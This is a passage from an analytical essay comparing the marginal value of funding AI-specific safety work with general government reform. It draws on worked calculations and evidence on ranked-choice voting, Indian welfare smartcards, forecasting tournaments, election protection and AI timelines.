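Suppose AI-specific work has $2 billion and reform has $40 billion. This gap is wider than the one between AI-specific work and the reforms a donor would usually consider. Suppose also that the AI share is 0.2 and the co-benefits are 0.3. Reform is then 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 times as important as removing AI risk, and it has 20 times as much money as AI-specific work. A dollar of AI-specific work therefore does 20 / 0.5 = 40 times as much good as a dollar of reform.

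Reform would have to be 40 times as tractable as AI-specific work to match its marginal value. That is possible, but the claim would need strong evidence, because Kwa expects the tractability of most problems to fall within a hundredfold range, and a 40-fold difference would span much of it.

The lead also depends on the assumption that AI-specific work could remove all the risk. If it could remove only half, however much money it had, the lead would fall to twentyfold. The calculation also assumes that solving a tenth of the institutional problem gives a tenth of the AI benefit. If risk fell five times as fast at today's level, perhaps because a regulator's first few engineers matter most, the AI share would count as 1.0 instead of 0.2, and AI-specific work would still lead about fifteenfold. If risk didn't fall until a legislature could pass a law, the first dollars spent on reform wouldn't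 reduce AI risk, and the lead would grow.

### How large could the co-benefits be?

The figure for co-benefits depends on how dangerous the donor thinks AI is. At Jones's value of a life, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, or about $34 trillion for the whole country. Co-benefits of 0.3 would then be worth about $10 trillion. To produce that much, a reform would have to make the $7 trillion federal budget about 7% more effective for twenty years. That would be a remarkable achievement, but it isn't an absurd figure for solving the problem completely.

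Now suppose the donor thinks the chance of death from AI is one in 10,000. Removing that risk is worth a hundredth as much, so the same $10 trillion is 30 times that value instead of 0.3 times. Adding the AI share gives 30.2, which is more than 20, so the reform is the better choice. Two donors who agree about everything a reform would achieve can therefore disagree about whether to fund it because they disagree about the size of the risk from AI.

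Counting future generations usually strengthens the case for AI-specific work, since a catastrophe would harm them far more than poor tax administration would. Reform can make up some of the difference by reducing other existential risks. Ord puts total existential risk at one in six and AI risk at one in ten, so the total is about 1.7 times AI risk. If a donor cares only about existential risk, *s* + *c* therefore can't exceed about 1.7, even for a reform that eliminated all existential risk. With equal tractability, that isn't enough to offset even a two-to-one funding gap.

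This limit applies to fields as a whole, so it doesn't rule out an unusually tractable reform or a poorly funded part of a field.

### Dividing a budget

The same condition shows how the world should divide its money between the two. An extra dollar does equal good in either when *G* ÷ *A* = *s* + *c*. In the example, this means spending $2 on AI-specific work for every $1 on reform, but the actual ratio is $1 for every $20. If reform's budget stayed at $40 billion, AI-specific spending would have to rise to $80 billion.

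Counting co-benefits extends Ord's "Principle of Proportionality", his rule for dividing money between risks, according to *A critique of The Precipice*. Each field then gets money in proportion to its total importance, not only its share of the risk.

The rule applies to the world's total spending, so a small donor shouldn't divide a gift in the same proportions. In the example, a donor with $3 million should give all of it to AI-specific work, because $3 million hardly changes the return in a $2 billion field. If the donor followed the rule's proportions and gave $1 million to reform, that million would do a fortieth as much good as it would in AI-specific work.

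### Small fields within large ones

Suppose the $40 billion for reform includes a niche that has a tenth of reform's importance but only $50 million in funding. Its importance is 0.05 *V*. Dividing this by $0.05 billion gives 1 *V* per billion dollars, compared with 0.5 *V* for AI-specific work, so the next dollar does twice as much good in the niche.

| Field | Importance, as a multiple of *V* | Spending | Good done by the next dollar, compared with AI-specific work |
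| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-specific work | 1 | $2 billion | 1 |
| General reform | 0.5 | $40 billion | 0.025 |
| Reform niche | 0.05 | $50 million | 2 |
| AI niche | 0.1 | $50 million | 4 |

The benefits and spending counted for the niche should cover the same work. If an advocate counted only the $50 million but claimed all the benefits of general reform, the niche would look 20 times as good as AI-specific work instead of twice as good. A critic could make the opposite mistake by comparing the niche's benefits with the full $40 billion, which would make it look 400 times worse than AI-specific work.

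AI-specific work has niches too. The niche in the last row has a tenth of the importance of AI-specific work as a whole and the same $50 million, and it scores twice as high as the reform niche. Comparing the best reform with the average AI project therefore unfairly favors reform.

The reform niche in this example has 10% of the field's importance but only about 0.1% of its money. A donor should try to find out why other funders have given it so little. Such gaps may exist even in a crowded field. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* says thousands of people already work on preventing war, but the field badly needs experts who understand both geopolitics and the risks of advanced AI.

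Returns in a niche can also fall quickly as funding grows. In the example, another $50 million would double the reform niche's budget and reduce its return to that of AI-specific work. Ignoring the AI niche for now, a donor with $10 million should give all of it to the reform niche. A donor with $500 million should give about $71 million to the reform niche and $429 million to AI-specific work, after which another dollar would be equally useful in either. So a large donor can agree that the reform niche is the best place for the next dollar and still put most of the money into AI-specific work.

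### Funders who value only the effect on AI

Some funders can count only the effect on AI, perhaps because their donors gave the money for that purpose. They therefore value the co-benefits at zero, which raises the advantage of AI-specific work over general reform from fortyfold to a hundredfold.

Whether the niche ranks above AI-specific work can depend on which benefits a funder counts. If 40% of the niche's value comes from AI, as it does for reform as a whole, the next dollar spent on the niche reduces AI risk only 0.8 times as much as a dollar spent on AI-specific work. A funder who values all the benefits should then choose the niche, and one who values only the AI benefits should choose AI-specific work, even if they agree on all the facts.

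A foundation with separate teams could fail to fund the niche. Measured in *V* per billion dollars, the next dollar spent there produces a benefit of 0.4 through AI and 0.6 through co-benefits. The AI team turns it down because AI-specific grants produce 0.5. A team that works on government might also turn it down if its own best grants produce 0.7. Yet the niche produces 1.0 in total, more than either alternative. To see this, someone at the foundation has to add the two benefits together.

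Funders can solve this by sharing the cost. Suppose a funder who cares about government pays $6 million of a $10 million project in the niche. The AI funder pays the remaining $4 million and gets the AI benefit of the whole $10 million. Each of the AI funder's dollars then reduces AI risk twice as much as it would in AI-specific work.

But this works only if the other $6 million would otherwise have gone to something that doesn't help with AI. If the partner would have spent it in the niche anyway, the AI funder adds only $4 million of work and would have done better with AI-specific grants. If the partner would have paid for the whole project, the AI funder mainly frees $4 million of the partner's money for something else. The AI funder could make its grant conditional on the partner's contribution, but it would still need to know what the partner would have done without the offer.

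### General spending that already lowers AI risk

Some general spending lowers AI risk but isn't counted in any total for AI safety. In 2024, OMB estimated that moving the most important civilian federal systems to new encryption designed to resist quantum computers would cost $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, or roughly $700 million a year. The same work now also protects against weaknesses that AI has found.

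Spending like this can make AI less neglected than it looks. Suppose $2 billion of the $40 billion in the example pays for the same kind of work that AI-specific donors would fund. The real budget for that work is then $4 billion, so the next dollar does half as much good. AI-specific work becomes twenty times as good as general reform instead of forty times, and the reform niche becomes four times as good as AI-specific work instead of twice.

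General spending should count in this way only if it uses up the same opportunities as AI-specific spending. For example, replacing old encryption leaves fewer systems for an AI security donor to protect, but it doesn't complete any of the experiments an alignment researcher wants to run, so the return on those experiments stays the same. A donor comparing particular projects should therefore consider what general spending has done in the same area, rather than subtract all of it from the neglectedness of AI.

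If an estimate of AI risk already assumes that governments will replace their encryption, lowering the estimate because that work is under way would count its benefit twice.

### When both kinds of work have to succeed

AI-specific work and general institutional reform are often useless without each other, so their benefits can't always be added up as separate amounts, as they have been so far. For example, new encryption standards protect nobody until someone adopts them, and an agency that is ready to adopt them can't do so until they exist.

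In October 2026, GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026) reported that none of 24 large federal agencies had fully prepared to switch to post-quantum cryptography. Some had no process for listing the systems that needed replacing, no plan for testing the new methods, or no staff who understood cryptography. The auditors had issued a confidential version in September 2025, so some agencies may have caught up since. Vought's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (June 2026) told agencies how to carry out a presidential order for a faster switch. According to Matishak and Martin, the order gives the most important systems until 2030 to change how they exchange keys and until 2031 to replace digital signatures, while Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish in 2027. An agency that doesn't know where its old encryption is would benefit more from a list of its systems than from another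 algorithm.

A simple model shows how this changes the comparison. Let *p* be the chance that researchers find a workable way to prevent a catastrophe and *q* the chance that governments get people to use it. As with designing an AI rule and getting a government to carry it out, the two chances multiply, so the chance of success is *pq* if they are independent. With equal tractability and logarithmic returns, the next dollar adds *qt* ÷ *A* to this chance if it goes to AI-specific work and *pt* ÷ *G* if it goes to reform. Leaving co-benefits aside, reform wins when

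*p* ÷ *q* > *G* ÷ *A*

With the example's budgets, reform would be the better choice only if researchers were more than 20 times as likely to succeed as governments. If researchers had an 80% chance, governments' chance would have to be below 4%. If one budget were only twice the other, reform would be the better choice when researchers had a 60% chance and governments had any chance below 30%. Weak institutions are therefore a much better argument for reform when the two budgets are close.

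In this model, progress in one kind of work makes the other more valuable. Suppose governments have a 10% chance of success and researchers have a 20% chance. Perfect institutions would then remove about 18% of the remaining risk. If researchers' chance rose to 60%, perfect institutions would remove about 57%. The AI benefit of reform would roughly triple, even though governments were no better or worse than before.

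Technical AI work can lower the value of reform when either would be enough by itself. If companies voluntarily adopt a safe method, the danger that a regulator could have prevented may disappear, and less of the value of better regulation then comes from its effect on AI. But if companies would use the method only when forced to, a technical breakthrough can make reform more valuable.

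## Do general reforms work, and soon enough?

Even if better government would help with AI, a donor still has to find a reform that improves government before the most important decisions about AI are made. The evidence on whether reforms work, and how quickly, is patchy. Voting reformers have won and lost many public votes, but few good studies show what their victories changed. Researchers have run stronger experiments on government services and forecasting, but mostly on problems that have little to do with AI.

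### New voting systems

In 2024 American reformers backed an unusually large number of state ballot measures to change how people vote, but voters in eight states rejected their proposals. Some measures proposed open primaries, in which candidates of every party compete on one ballot and the top few advance to the general election. Others proposed ranked choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates. If nobody has a majority of first choices, officials eliminate the last-placed candidate and move those ballots to the voters' next choices. Supporters raised about $110 million, far more than their opponents, according to the Associated Press' *Voters rejected historic election reforms across the US* (2024). That is about a fifth of what donors gave to all AI-specific work in 2025.

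John Opdycke, president of the advocacy group Open Primaries, thought some campaigns had started too early and relied on advertising without first building local support. How reformers packaged their proposals may also have mattered. Montana voted separately on open primaries, which got 49%, and ranked ballots, which got 40%, according to Brookings' *The future of the instant runoff election reform*. A campaign that combined them could have caused the more popular one to fail.

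The next state-level attempt also failed. In November 2026, Massachusetts voters rejected a primary open to all parties, with the top two candidates advancing, by 61% to 39% (Ruiz-Macias, 2026, *How Massachusetts Voters Decided on Nine Ballot Questions*). The campaign was less expensive than the previous one, since even the most expensive question on the ballot, about marijuana, cost the two sides together nearly $6.5 million. *Odd bedfellows* (Lisinski, 2026) describes an opposition that included both main parties, labour unions and progressive activists.

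Ranked-choice voting is much easier to pass in cities. Mantell (2026), writing for the advocacy group FairVote in *Ranked Choice Voting Continues Momentum on Election Day 2026*, counted 36 wins, including one still provisional, in the last 38 city votes on it. Winger (2026), in *Ranked Choice Voting Leads in Longmont, Colorado and Irvine, California*, reports that Longmont adopted it in 2026 but that it lost in Honolulu. Reformers choose which cities to try, so the 95% success rate doesn't mean that any city would agree. City councils also have little say over AI companies, so most of the winnable votes are in places that matter little to a donor trying to reduce AI risk.

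Alaska is the main exception. Its voters narrowly adopted a top-four open primary and ranked ballots in 2020 and first used them in 2022. An attempt to repeal the system in 2024 failed by 743 votes out of about 321,000 (Percival 2026, *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*). Another attempt in 2026 failed by 54% to 46% (Huang 2026, *Results in Alaska’s 2026 ranked choice voting elections*). So a donor who paid for the original victory would have had to help defend it twice within six years, and would have nearly lost it the first time.

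### What the new ballots changed

The most encouraging study is also from Alaska. Wright, Reilly and Lublin (2025), in *Assessing Alaska's top-4 primary and ranked choice voting electoral reform*, compared elections before and after the change, including rematches between the same candidates. They also surveyed candidates about their views and examined the coalitions legislators formed. More extremists ran under the new rules, but the winners were more likely to be centrists who would work with the other party.

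The rematches help because they hold the candidates constant while the rules change, but the year also changes, and voters in 2022 had different worries from voters in 2020. The study covers only one state and the first legislature elected this way. Alaska's House also had cross-party majorities for several years before the reform, so the new ballots can't explain all of the cooperation.

Ranked ballots often have no direct effect on who wins. The Associated Press examined nearly 150 races in 16 places that used them in 2024, and only 30% needed a ranked count. Nationwide, three candidates won after trailing on first choices. The reform might still work by changing who runs and how they campaign, which these figures don't measure. But Larry Jacobs, a political scientist at the University of Minnesota, told the AP there was little evidence that it had reduced polarisation or negative campaigning.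 *Does Ranked Choice Voting Reduce Racial Polarization* found no apparent reduction in voting along racial lines. For top-two primaries, the University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government calls the evidence on polarisation mixed.

Part of the trouble may be the way votes are counted. In *Beyond the Spoiler Effect*, Atkinson, Foley and Ganz (2024) point to Alaska's first ranked election, a 2022 special election for the US House. Most voters who had a preference favored the Republican Nick Begich over each of the other two main candidates, but he had the fewest first choices and was eliminated first. A Condorcet method elects whichever candidate would beat every rival head to head, so it would have chosen Begich. In the paper's model, built from survey data, Condorcet methods produced substantially more moderate winners.

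That model assumed voters knew where all the candidates stood and ranked every one of them. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (McCune, Jones and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt it with more realistic voters, some of whom ranked only a few candidates. The difference between the methods largely disappeared, which weakens the case for reform through a better counting method.

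Elections may at least have become closer. *Simpler Than You Think* (2026) found that the average winning margin in Alaska's statewide races fell by 11.4 percentage points between 2020 and 2024, a drop of 42%. In New York City's primaries it fell by 9.2 points, or 31%, between 2017 and 2021. But the candidates also changed between those years. Many New York incumbents had reached their term limits by 2021, and open seats usually attract closer contests whatever the voting method.

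Better decisions are harder to find. According to FairVote's *What to expect in Alaska’s primary on August 18*, a cross-party coalition in 2025 passed the largest school funding increase in the state's history and then overrode the governor's veto. Bipartisan majorities also passed bills on public pensions and election rules, but these did not become law, as The Alaska Current's *Alaska’s bipartisan legislative majorities have strong primary showing* (2026) explains. News From The States gives a less favorable account of the same legislature, citing a record number of vetoes and no agreement on a gas pipeline or the long-term budget.

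The coalition passed a school funding law that a more divided legislature might not have passed. Whether that was a better decision depends on one's view of school spending, and a donor can learn very little from it about how the same legislators would handle a technical question about AI. The law also came between four and five years after the vote on the new system.

### Paying people properly in India

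The evidence on state capacity is much better when a government does the same thing in thousands of places, because researchers can introduce a reform in some places first and compare them with the rest. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016) did this in *Building State Capacity*, with welfare payments in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. The state was replacing a system in which officials handled pensions and wages for public works, and could keep some of the money. Under the new system, people identified themselves with a fingerprint and a smartcard, and an agent in the village paid them.

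The researchers randomised the order in which 157 subdistricts, with 19 million people, received the smartcards. After about two years, only around half the payments in the first group of subdistricts had moved to the new system. The researchers compared all the subdistricts in that group with those still waiting, so the results include places where the rollout had stalled. People on the public works scheme got their wages sooner and spent about a fifth less time collecting them. The share of money that went missing between the government's accounts and workers' households fell by about 41%.

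The system cost about $4 million a year to run for the works scheme. It saved workers time worth roughly that much, and reduced missing money by several times more. Few political reforms have been shown to produce benefits this large relative to their cost.

But the smartcards improved how the government carried out decisions. State capacity also includes choosing what to do, and the smartcards didn't make anyone in the state capital better at that. Similar technology also doesn't guarantee similar results elsewhere. When the same three researchers studied fingerprint checks for food rations in Jharkhand, another Indian state, the checks didn't measurably reduce theft, and some people who hadn't linked an identity number to their ration card lost food they were entitled to. The two programs differed in how officials used the technology and where the losses had been coming from.

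An experiment in Brazil, reported in *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), came closer to testing decisions. Researchers working with 2,150 municipalities invited randomly selected mayors to a short session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes on time. More than a year later, municipalities whose mayors were invited and attended were about 10 percentage points more likely to be sending the letters.

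This reform was cheap and quick, and it changed what governments did. But the policy involved was simple, cost little and offended almost nobody. A mayor who will send reminder letters after hearing about the evidence might not impose a costly safety rule on a large company after hearing equally good evidence.

There will probably never be evidence this strong for reforms to a single AI agency. A country has only one such agency, so researchers can't randomise the reforms across agencies or compare it with a second one. Donors will have to rely on weaker evidence, such as whether the agency fills its posts or finishes its tests on time.

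### Forecasts that officials don't use

Forecasting is the part of public reasoning that researchers have measured best. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a tournament in which five university-led teams predicted world events. A typical question was whether a particular government would fall by a certain date. The forecasters gave probabilities, and the organisers scored them by the squared difference between each probability and the outcome, so confident mistakes received the worst scores.

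The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned its volunteers to different conditions. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers and colleagues, 2014) found that training in probability and working in groups each made people more accurate. The training took about an hour and improved scores by 6% to 11% over the four years, according to Chang and colleagues (2016). The project also put the best 2% of its forecasters into elite teams, whose members became known as superforecasters, and they did better still. The project achieved this accuracy cheaply, since volunteers got only a gift card worth about $250 a year.

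Getting officials to use the forecasts was harder. From 2010 until around 2020, the American intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market where analysts with access to secret information could trade on their expectations. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) attributed its failure to catch on more to bureaucratic obstacles than to the quality of its forecasts. Britain started a forecasting platform for officials, Cosmic Bazaar, in 2020. Within about a year, 1,300 people in 41 departments and several allied governments had made more than 10,000 forecasts, according to *The Economist*. That is impressive participation, but it is much harder to name a decision that the forecasts changed.

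A more accurate forecast might not change what anyone does. Suppose a minister will stockpile a medicine if the chance of a shortage is above 10%. Learning that the chance is 30% rather than 40% makes the minister's estimate more accurate but doesn't affect the stockpile. A forecast matters when it moves someone across their threshold for acting, and most questions in forecasting tournaments don't correspond to anybody's decision.

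Good general forecasters have also done badly on AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and subject experts about long-term dangers and the events that might lead up to them. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. The two groups also spent months trying to persuade each other about the risk of extinction from AI, with very little success. At the end, the median superforecaster put that risk at 0.38% by 2100, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

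Missing this event counts against the hope that general forecasting skill will carry over to AI without specialised work, though one miss doesn't discredit people with a long record of accuracy. A ministry that relied on the best forecasters in 2022 would have planned for slower progress than one that asked the experts, and both would have underestimated how fast AI would advance.

### Choosing how to protect an election

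Some institutional work tries to keep a system from getting worse. In the spring of 2026, Power for Democracies, which advises donors, reviewed ways to protect that year's American elections. Its post, *What are high-leverage tactics for US election protection in 2026?*, is useful because it sets out its whole review procedure and the evidence behind each recommendation.

The staff assessed eight threats, asking whether each had occurred in the United States in the past 30 years, what it had done in other countries, whether the American system would soften its effect, and whether the danger was growing. They considered a threat important if it could shift turnout or vote share by at least one percentage point in competitive places, or seriously damage the certification of results or the peaceful transfer of power. They rated a threat "high" only if it had done harm on that scale in the US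 or a comparable democracy, was escalating or out of control, and no safeguard was likely to stop it. Five experts separately named the threats that worried them most.

The staff then filtered the possible responses. They dropped any that large organisations already dominated, such as lawsuits and mass voter mobilisation, because a few million dollars more was unlikely to make a difference. They also dropped any that nobody could finish before November. Each remaining tactic needed at least one credible evaluation or well-documented success, and a plausible account of how it would work at a useful scale.

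| Recommended tactic | Main evidence | Experts in favour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Volunteers, lawyers and independent observers in contested districts | Field experiment in Colombia; survey experiments; Illinois case study | 5 of 5 |
| Officials explaining election security in advance | Survey experiment with 10,000 Americans | 3 of 5 |
| Warning voters about false claims before they hear them | Dozens of survey experiments | 3 of 5 |
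| Trusted local people who discourage political violence | Randomised trial in Nigeria | 2 of 5 |

The Colombian experiment tested a large programme that encouraged citizens to watch for problems and report them. Reports of irregularities went up. More importantly, campaigns seemed to manipulate votes less when they knew about the programme. In Nigeria, a community campaign against electoral violence reduced violence and raised turnout, and the effects reached people who had only heard about the campaign from others. The American survey found that telling people about security measures in advance increased their trust in elections and offset some of the suspicion caused by slow results.

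The field evidence comes from countries very different from the United States, and it doesn't match the threat that alarmed the experts most. All five worried about immigration agents or soldiers near polling places, and an observer who deters a local campaign from buying votes may not deter a federal agency. The survey experiments used Americans but measured questionnaire answers, and Power for Democracies itself doubts that the effects will be as strong when people have to go out and vote. It also says its staff did the review in less than a month, with a lot of help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and probably missed relevant studies.

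In the comments, a reader made the more basic objection that a checklist discards the information a donor needs to rank the options. A tactic's value is the product of several factors, including how bad the threat is, how likely it is and how much the tactic reduces it. Each can vary tenfold or more between options, but a checklist records only whether an option meets each criterion. The reader added that most of the expected damage to a democracy, like that from global catastrophes, probably comes from unlikely but very severe events.

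An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose one threat has a 50% chance of doing 1 unit of harm, and a well-tested tactic would cut that expected harm by a fifth. The tactic would prevent 1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 units of expected harm. A second threat has a 2% chance of doing 1,000 units of harm, and a tactic with much thinner evidence would cut that expected harm by a twentieth. This tactic would prevent 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 1 unit, ten times as much, but a checklist could easily reject it and pass the first.

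Power for Democracies replied that it was filtering options, not looking for the best one. It said the field mainly lacks basic evidence about which threats have done harm and which tactics have worked. Without that evidence, it argued, a probability is largely a guess. It also rejected the comparison with global catastrophes, because would-be autocrats in other countries have used most of the same methods before. Its data could inform numerical estimates others were already making, often with less evidence. The author conceded that the title shouldn't have used a superlative.

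The reply's concern about guesses is reasonable, because if the second threat's chance is really 0.1% and not 2%, its tactic is worth 0.05, half as much as the tested one. But the objection is right about ranking. A donor with $1 million has to put one tactic ahead of another, and will do some rough multiplication whether or not anyone writes it down. The rating system also keeps unprecedented threats out of the published recommendations. According to the reply, American precedent was only a source of data and never a filter, but a threat with no precedent in any comparable democracy couldn't be rated "high", and the recommendations cover only threats rated "high". The review is more useful for ruling out weak ideas than for finding the best one.

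### Too slow for AI

Holden Karnofsky, who developed the three-factor method, has argued against concentrating on general institutions because reform is too slow compared with AI progress, and because nobody can predict the long-run effects of something like a new voting system as circumstances change. He would rather start from the measures that would most reduce the largest risks and then look for institutional changes that support them.

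The first objection is easy to put into numbers. Suppose there is an even chance that the decisive period for AI comes within the next five years, and that the chance in any year is the same, provided it hasn't already come. Each year then has about a 13% chance. The probability that a project finishes in time is

(1/2)^(*t*/*m*)

where *t* is the number of years the project takes and *m* is the number of years within which the decisive period has an even chance of arriving. With *m* = 5, a two-year project keeps 76% of its value for AI, and a ten-year reform keeps 25%.

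| Even chance of the decisive period within | Two-year project keeps | Five-year reform keeps | Ten-year reform keeps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | 50% | 18% | 3% |
| 5 years | 76% | 50% | 25% |
| 10 years | 87% | 71% | 50% |
| 20 years | 93% | 84% | 71% |

If there is an even chance that the decisive period comes within five years, a ten-year reform has to be about three times as good as a two-year project to make up for the delay. For a donor who expects the decisive period within two years, the reform has to be 16 times as good. For a donor who thinks in terms of twenty years, it has to be only about a third better, and other disagreements matter far more.

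The model undervalues reforms that deliver part of their benefit early. If a ten-year programme to improve hiring delivered its benefit at a steady rate, an average of 54% of the benefit would be in place when the decisive period arrived. An electoral reform is more like the all-or-nothing case, because it brings no benefit until it is enacted.

The table may also overstate the value of slow reforms because it assumes a constant yearly chance, which leaves a sizable probability that the decisive period still hasn't come after ten or fifteen years. If people instead expect it around the fifth year, with a standard deviation of two years, a two-year project has about a 93% chance of finishing in time and a ten-year reform has a chance below 1%. Someone who is fairly confident about the date should rate slow reforms much lower than the table does.

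Recent progress gives some reason to expect the risk to rise over the next few years. METR, which tests AI capabilities, measures the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, based on how long the tasks would take a skilled person. It reported on 20 November 2026 that this length has been doubling about every 3.6 months on its tasks, which mostly involve software. The length was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

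Alaska first used its new system nearly two years after voting for it. At METR's rate, the 27 hours would double between six and seven times in two years, roughly a hundredfold increase, to more than a year of full-time work. AI could therefore be very different by the time a reform that starts today has any effect. But the trend may slow, and being able to do long software tasks isn't the same as being dangerous, so a donor can't get a value for *m* from METR's figures.

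Delay matters much less to a donor who values everything a reform does. In the earlier example, AI-specific work did 40 times as much good per dollar as general reform, and three fifths of reform's benefits had nothing to do with AI. If AI-specific work takes two years and reform takes ten, the advantage rises only to 43 times, because better schools and hospitals are still worth having if they arrive late. For a funder who counts only the effect on AI, the advantage rises from 100 times to about 300. (This assumes that the other benefits survive whatever AI does in the meantime, which is generous to reform.)

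### Hard to predict

Alaska's experience also supports Karnofsky's second objection. Reformers expected an open primary to give voters a wider choice. KYUK (2026) reports that national groups spent more than $2 million on getting little-known candidates into the final four to split the other side's vote, which reformers probably didn't foresee.

In the same year's Senate race, a retired teacher, Daniel J. Sullivan, reached the general election alongside the sitting senator, Dan S. Sullivan. According to Percival, *The New York Times* reported that operatives aligned with the Democratic candidate, Mary Peltola, had helped recruit candidates to weaken the senator. Peltola denied knowing about this, and the teacher denied that the candidacy was illegitimate. Peltola won with a majority of first choices, and Huang calculates that a ranked count would have given the same result, so the second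 Sullivan probably didn't decide the election. Such a candidate could have decided a closer race, or one without rankings.

These surprises came within six years of the vote, in one small state, and concerned the reform's most direct effect, on how people run for office. Its effect on AI policy is several steps less direct. Political operatives have strong reasons to find the weak points in new rules, and they will keep looking after the researchers have finished their study.

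The objection is strongest against reforms that are supposed to improve all decisions at once. It is much weaker when there are few steps between the reform and a result that people can check. The Indian government could see within two years whether workers were getting their wages, and could have gone back to the old system if they weren't. A reform whose distant effects are uncertain could also turn out better than expected, but a donor can't use that uncertainty as grounds for claiming a large benefit for AI.

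### Can reform be quick enough?

One reply to the first objection is that defending an institution is often quicker than building one. The 2024 campaign to keep Alaska's system took full effect on the day of the vote. If 372 voters had switched sides, reformers would have had to pass a new ballot measure and wait again for the first election under it. The tactics in the election protection review had to work within about five months. A project of that length keeps 94% of its value for AI if the decisive period has an even chance of coming within five years.

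However, speed helps only if the institution matters for AI. Keeping ranked ballots in Alaska affects only three members of Congress. Preventing a disputed national election could matter much more, because a government fighting over who won cannot handle an emergency well. Defending existing institutions also only keeps them as good as they are now. If the present government would handle AI badly, protecting it prevents further decline but doesn't fix the original problem.

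Another reply is that some dangers from AI may arrive slowly, which would give reform longer to work. Governments could hand over decisions to AI systems one by one, or a few companies could gain political power over many years, with no single decisive moment. Suppose 30% of the risk is of this slower kind, with an even chance of becoming decisive within twenty years, and the rest has an even chance of doing so within five. A ten-year reform then keeps 39% of its value for AI, compared with 25% if all the risk were of the faster kind. A two-year project keeps 81%, which is about twice the reform's share rather than three times.

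This strengthens the case for general reform, though not enough to justify the slowest kinds. It also changes which reforms look best. Faster emergency procedures would do little about a gradual shift of power to companies, but stronger courts or rules on political donations might do a lot.

The most hopeful reply is that AI could speed up reform itself. Power for Democracies finished its evidence review in under a month, partly because Claude did much of the searching. Officials could use similar tools to find contradictions in old regulations, draft replacements, or identify unnecessary steps in hiring. If reforms took four years instead of ten, they would keep 57% of their value for AI in the five-year case, rather than 25%.

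AI-assisted reform can help with the most serious dangers only if AI becomes good enough to improve institutions well before it becomes dangerous. If the gap is less than about three years, few large institutions will have changed in time, even with excellent advice. AI also speeds up technical research, where a model can write the code and run the experiment itself, so AI-specific work may gain more from AI than reform does.

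Much of the delay in politics isn't caused by a shortage of analysis. In Nevada, an initiative to amend the constitution has to win two consecutive elections, and more computing power can't bring the second vote forward. Voters there approved open primaries and ranked ballots in 2022 and rejected them in 2024.

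## What does more AI-specific work achieve?

A few people have estimated what it costs to lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, for instance from 5% to 4.99%. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, a reduction of that size would save 800,000 lives on average. The published estimates range from less than $5 million to $10 billion, and each depends on at least one number that nobody has measured.

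### Rebuilding one estimate

The $10 billion comes from Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*. They acknowledge that there is no hard evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work, so they use two deliberately low guesses. One is that the chance of an AI catastrophe as bad as human extinction is at least 0.1% over the coming century, although expert judgement tends to put it between 1% and 10%. The other is that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. Multiplying them gives

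0.1% × 1% = 0.001%

So $1 billion removes 0.001 points of risk, and removing 0.01 points costs $10 billion. Since both guesses are meant to be minimums, $10 billion is closer to an upper limit on the cost than to a best estimate.

At $10 billion for 800,000 lives, each life costs $12,500, about three times the paper's figure for malaria nets. The paper still rates AI work as more cost-effective because a catastrophe would also prevent future lives. On the most cautious of its three estimates, 100 trillion people are still to come, and $100 spent on AI then does as much good as saving 100 lives. The number of future people affects how much a reduction in risk is worth, but not how much it costs.

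The cost is equally sensitive to both guesses, but they aren't equally well supported. Replacing the 0.1% with 5%, the median answer in a survey of 352 AI researchers, lowers the cost to $200 million. That survey measures only opinion, but there is no survey for the 1%. The original $10 billion would fall to $1 billion if spending $1 billion averted 10% of catastrophes, and rise to $100 billion if it averted 0.1%.

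The 1% estimate is also out of date. When Greaves and MacAskill wrote, the only major foundation with AI risk as a key focus was spending under $30 million a year on it, so $1 billion would have been more than thirty years of its giving. Donors now expect to commit nearly $2 billion in 2026 alone. If, as a guess, the field had received $500 million in total by 2021, another $1 billion would have tripled its funding then, but would add only 29% to the $3.5 billion recorded by November 2026. If returns are logarithmic, the next $1 billion would avert about 0.23% of catastrophes instead of 1%. The cost of reducing the risk by 0.01 percentage points then rises to $44 billion if the risk is 0.1%, or about $900 million if it is 5%.

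### How far the newer estimates disagree

Some estimates are made per worker instead of per dollar. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* measures risk in microdooms, each a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe, so 0.01 percentage points is 100 microdooms. Its main model assumes logarithmic returns and that a field of 100,000 people would remove 20 percentage points of risk. With 350 people in the field, one more career averts 49 microdooms, which is roughly 0.20 ÷ (350 × ln 100,000). With the 1,100 people counted in 2025, the same formula gives 16. If a career costs $5 million in salary and overheads (an invented figure), reducing risk by 0.01 percentage points costs about $10 million in the smaller field and $32 million in the larger one.

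The post also considers a case that assumes a tenth of the workers do 90% of the good and the field already removes 10 percentage points of risk. The average worker then averts 286 microdooms, but the median worker averts only 31. A donor who pays for a typical new hire would therefore get about a ninth of the average benefit.

Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, assumed that each doubling of the total research done so far cuts AI risk by 5% of its current level. Hazem took the idea of a fixed cut per doubling from a comment on an older post, *Expected impact of a career in AI safety*. That post had used the average worker's effect as the effect of adding one more worker. The 5% figure is the lower end of the range another commenter suggested.

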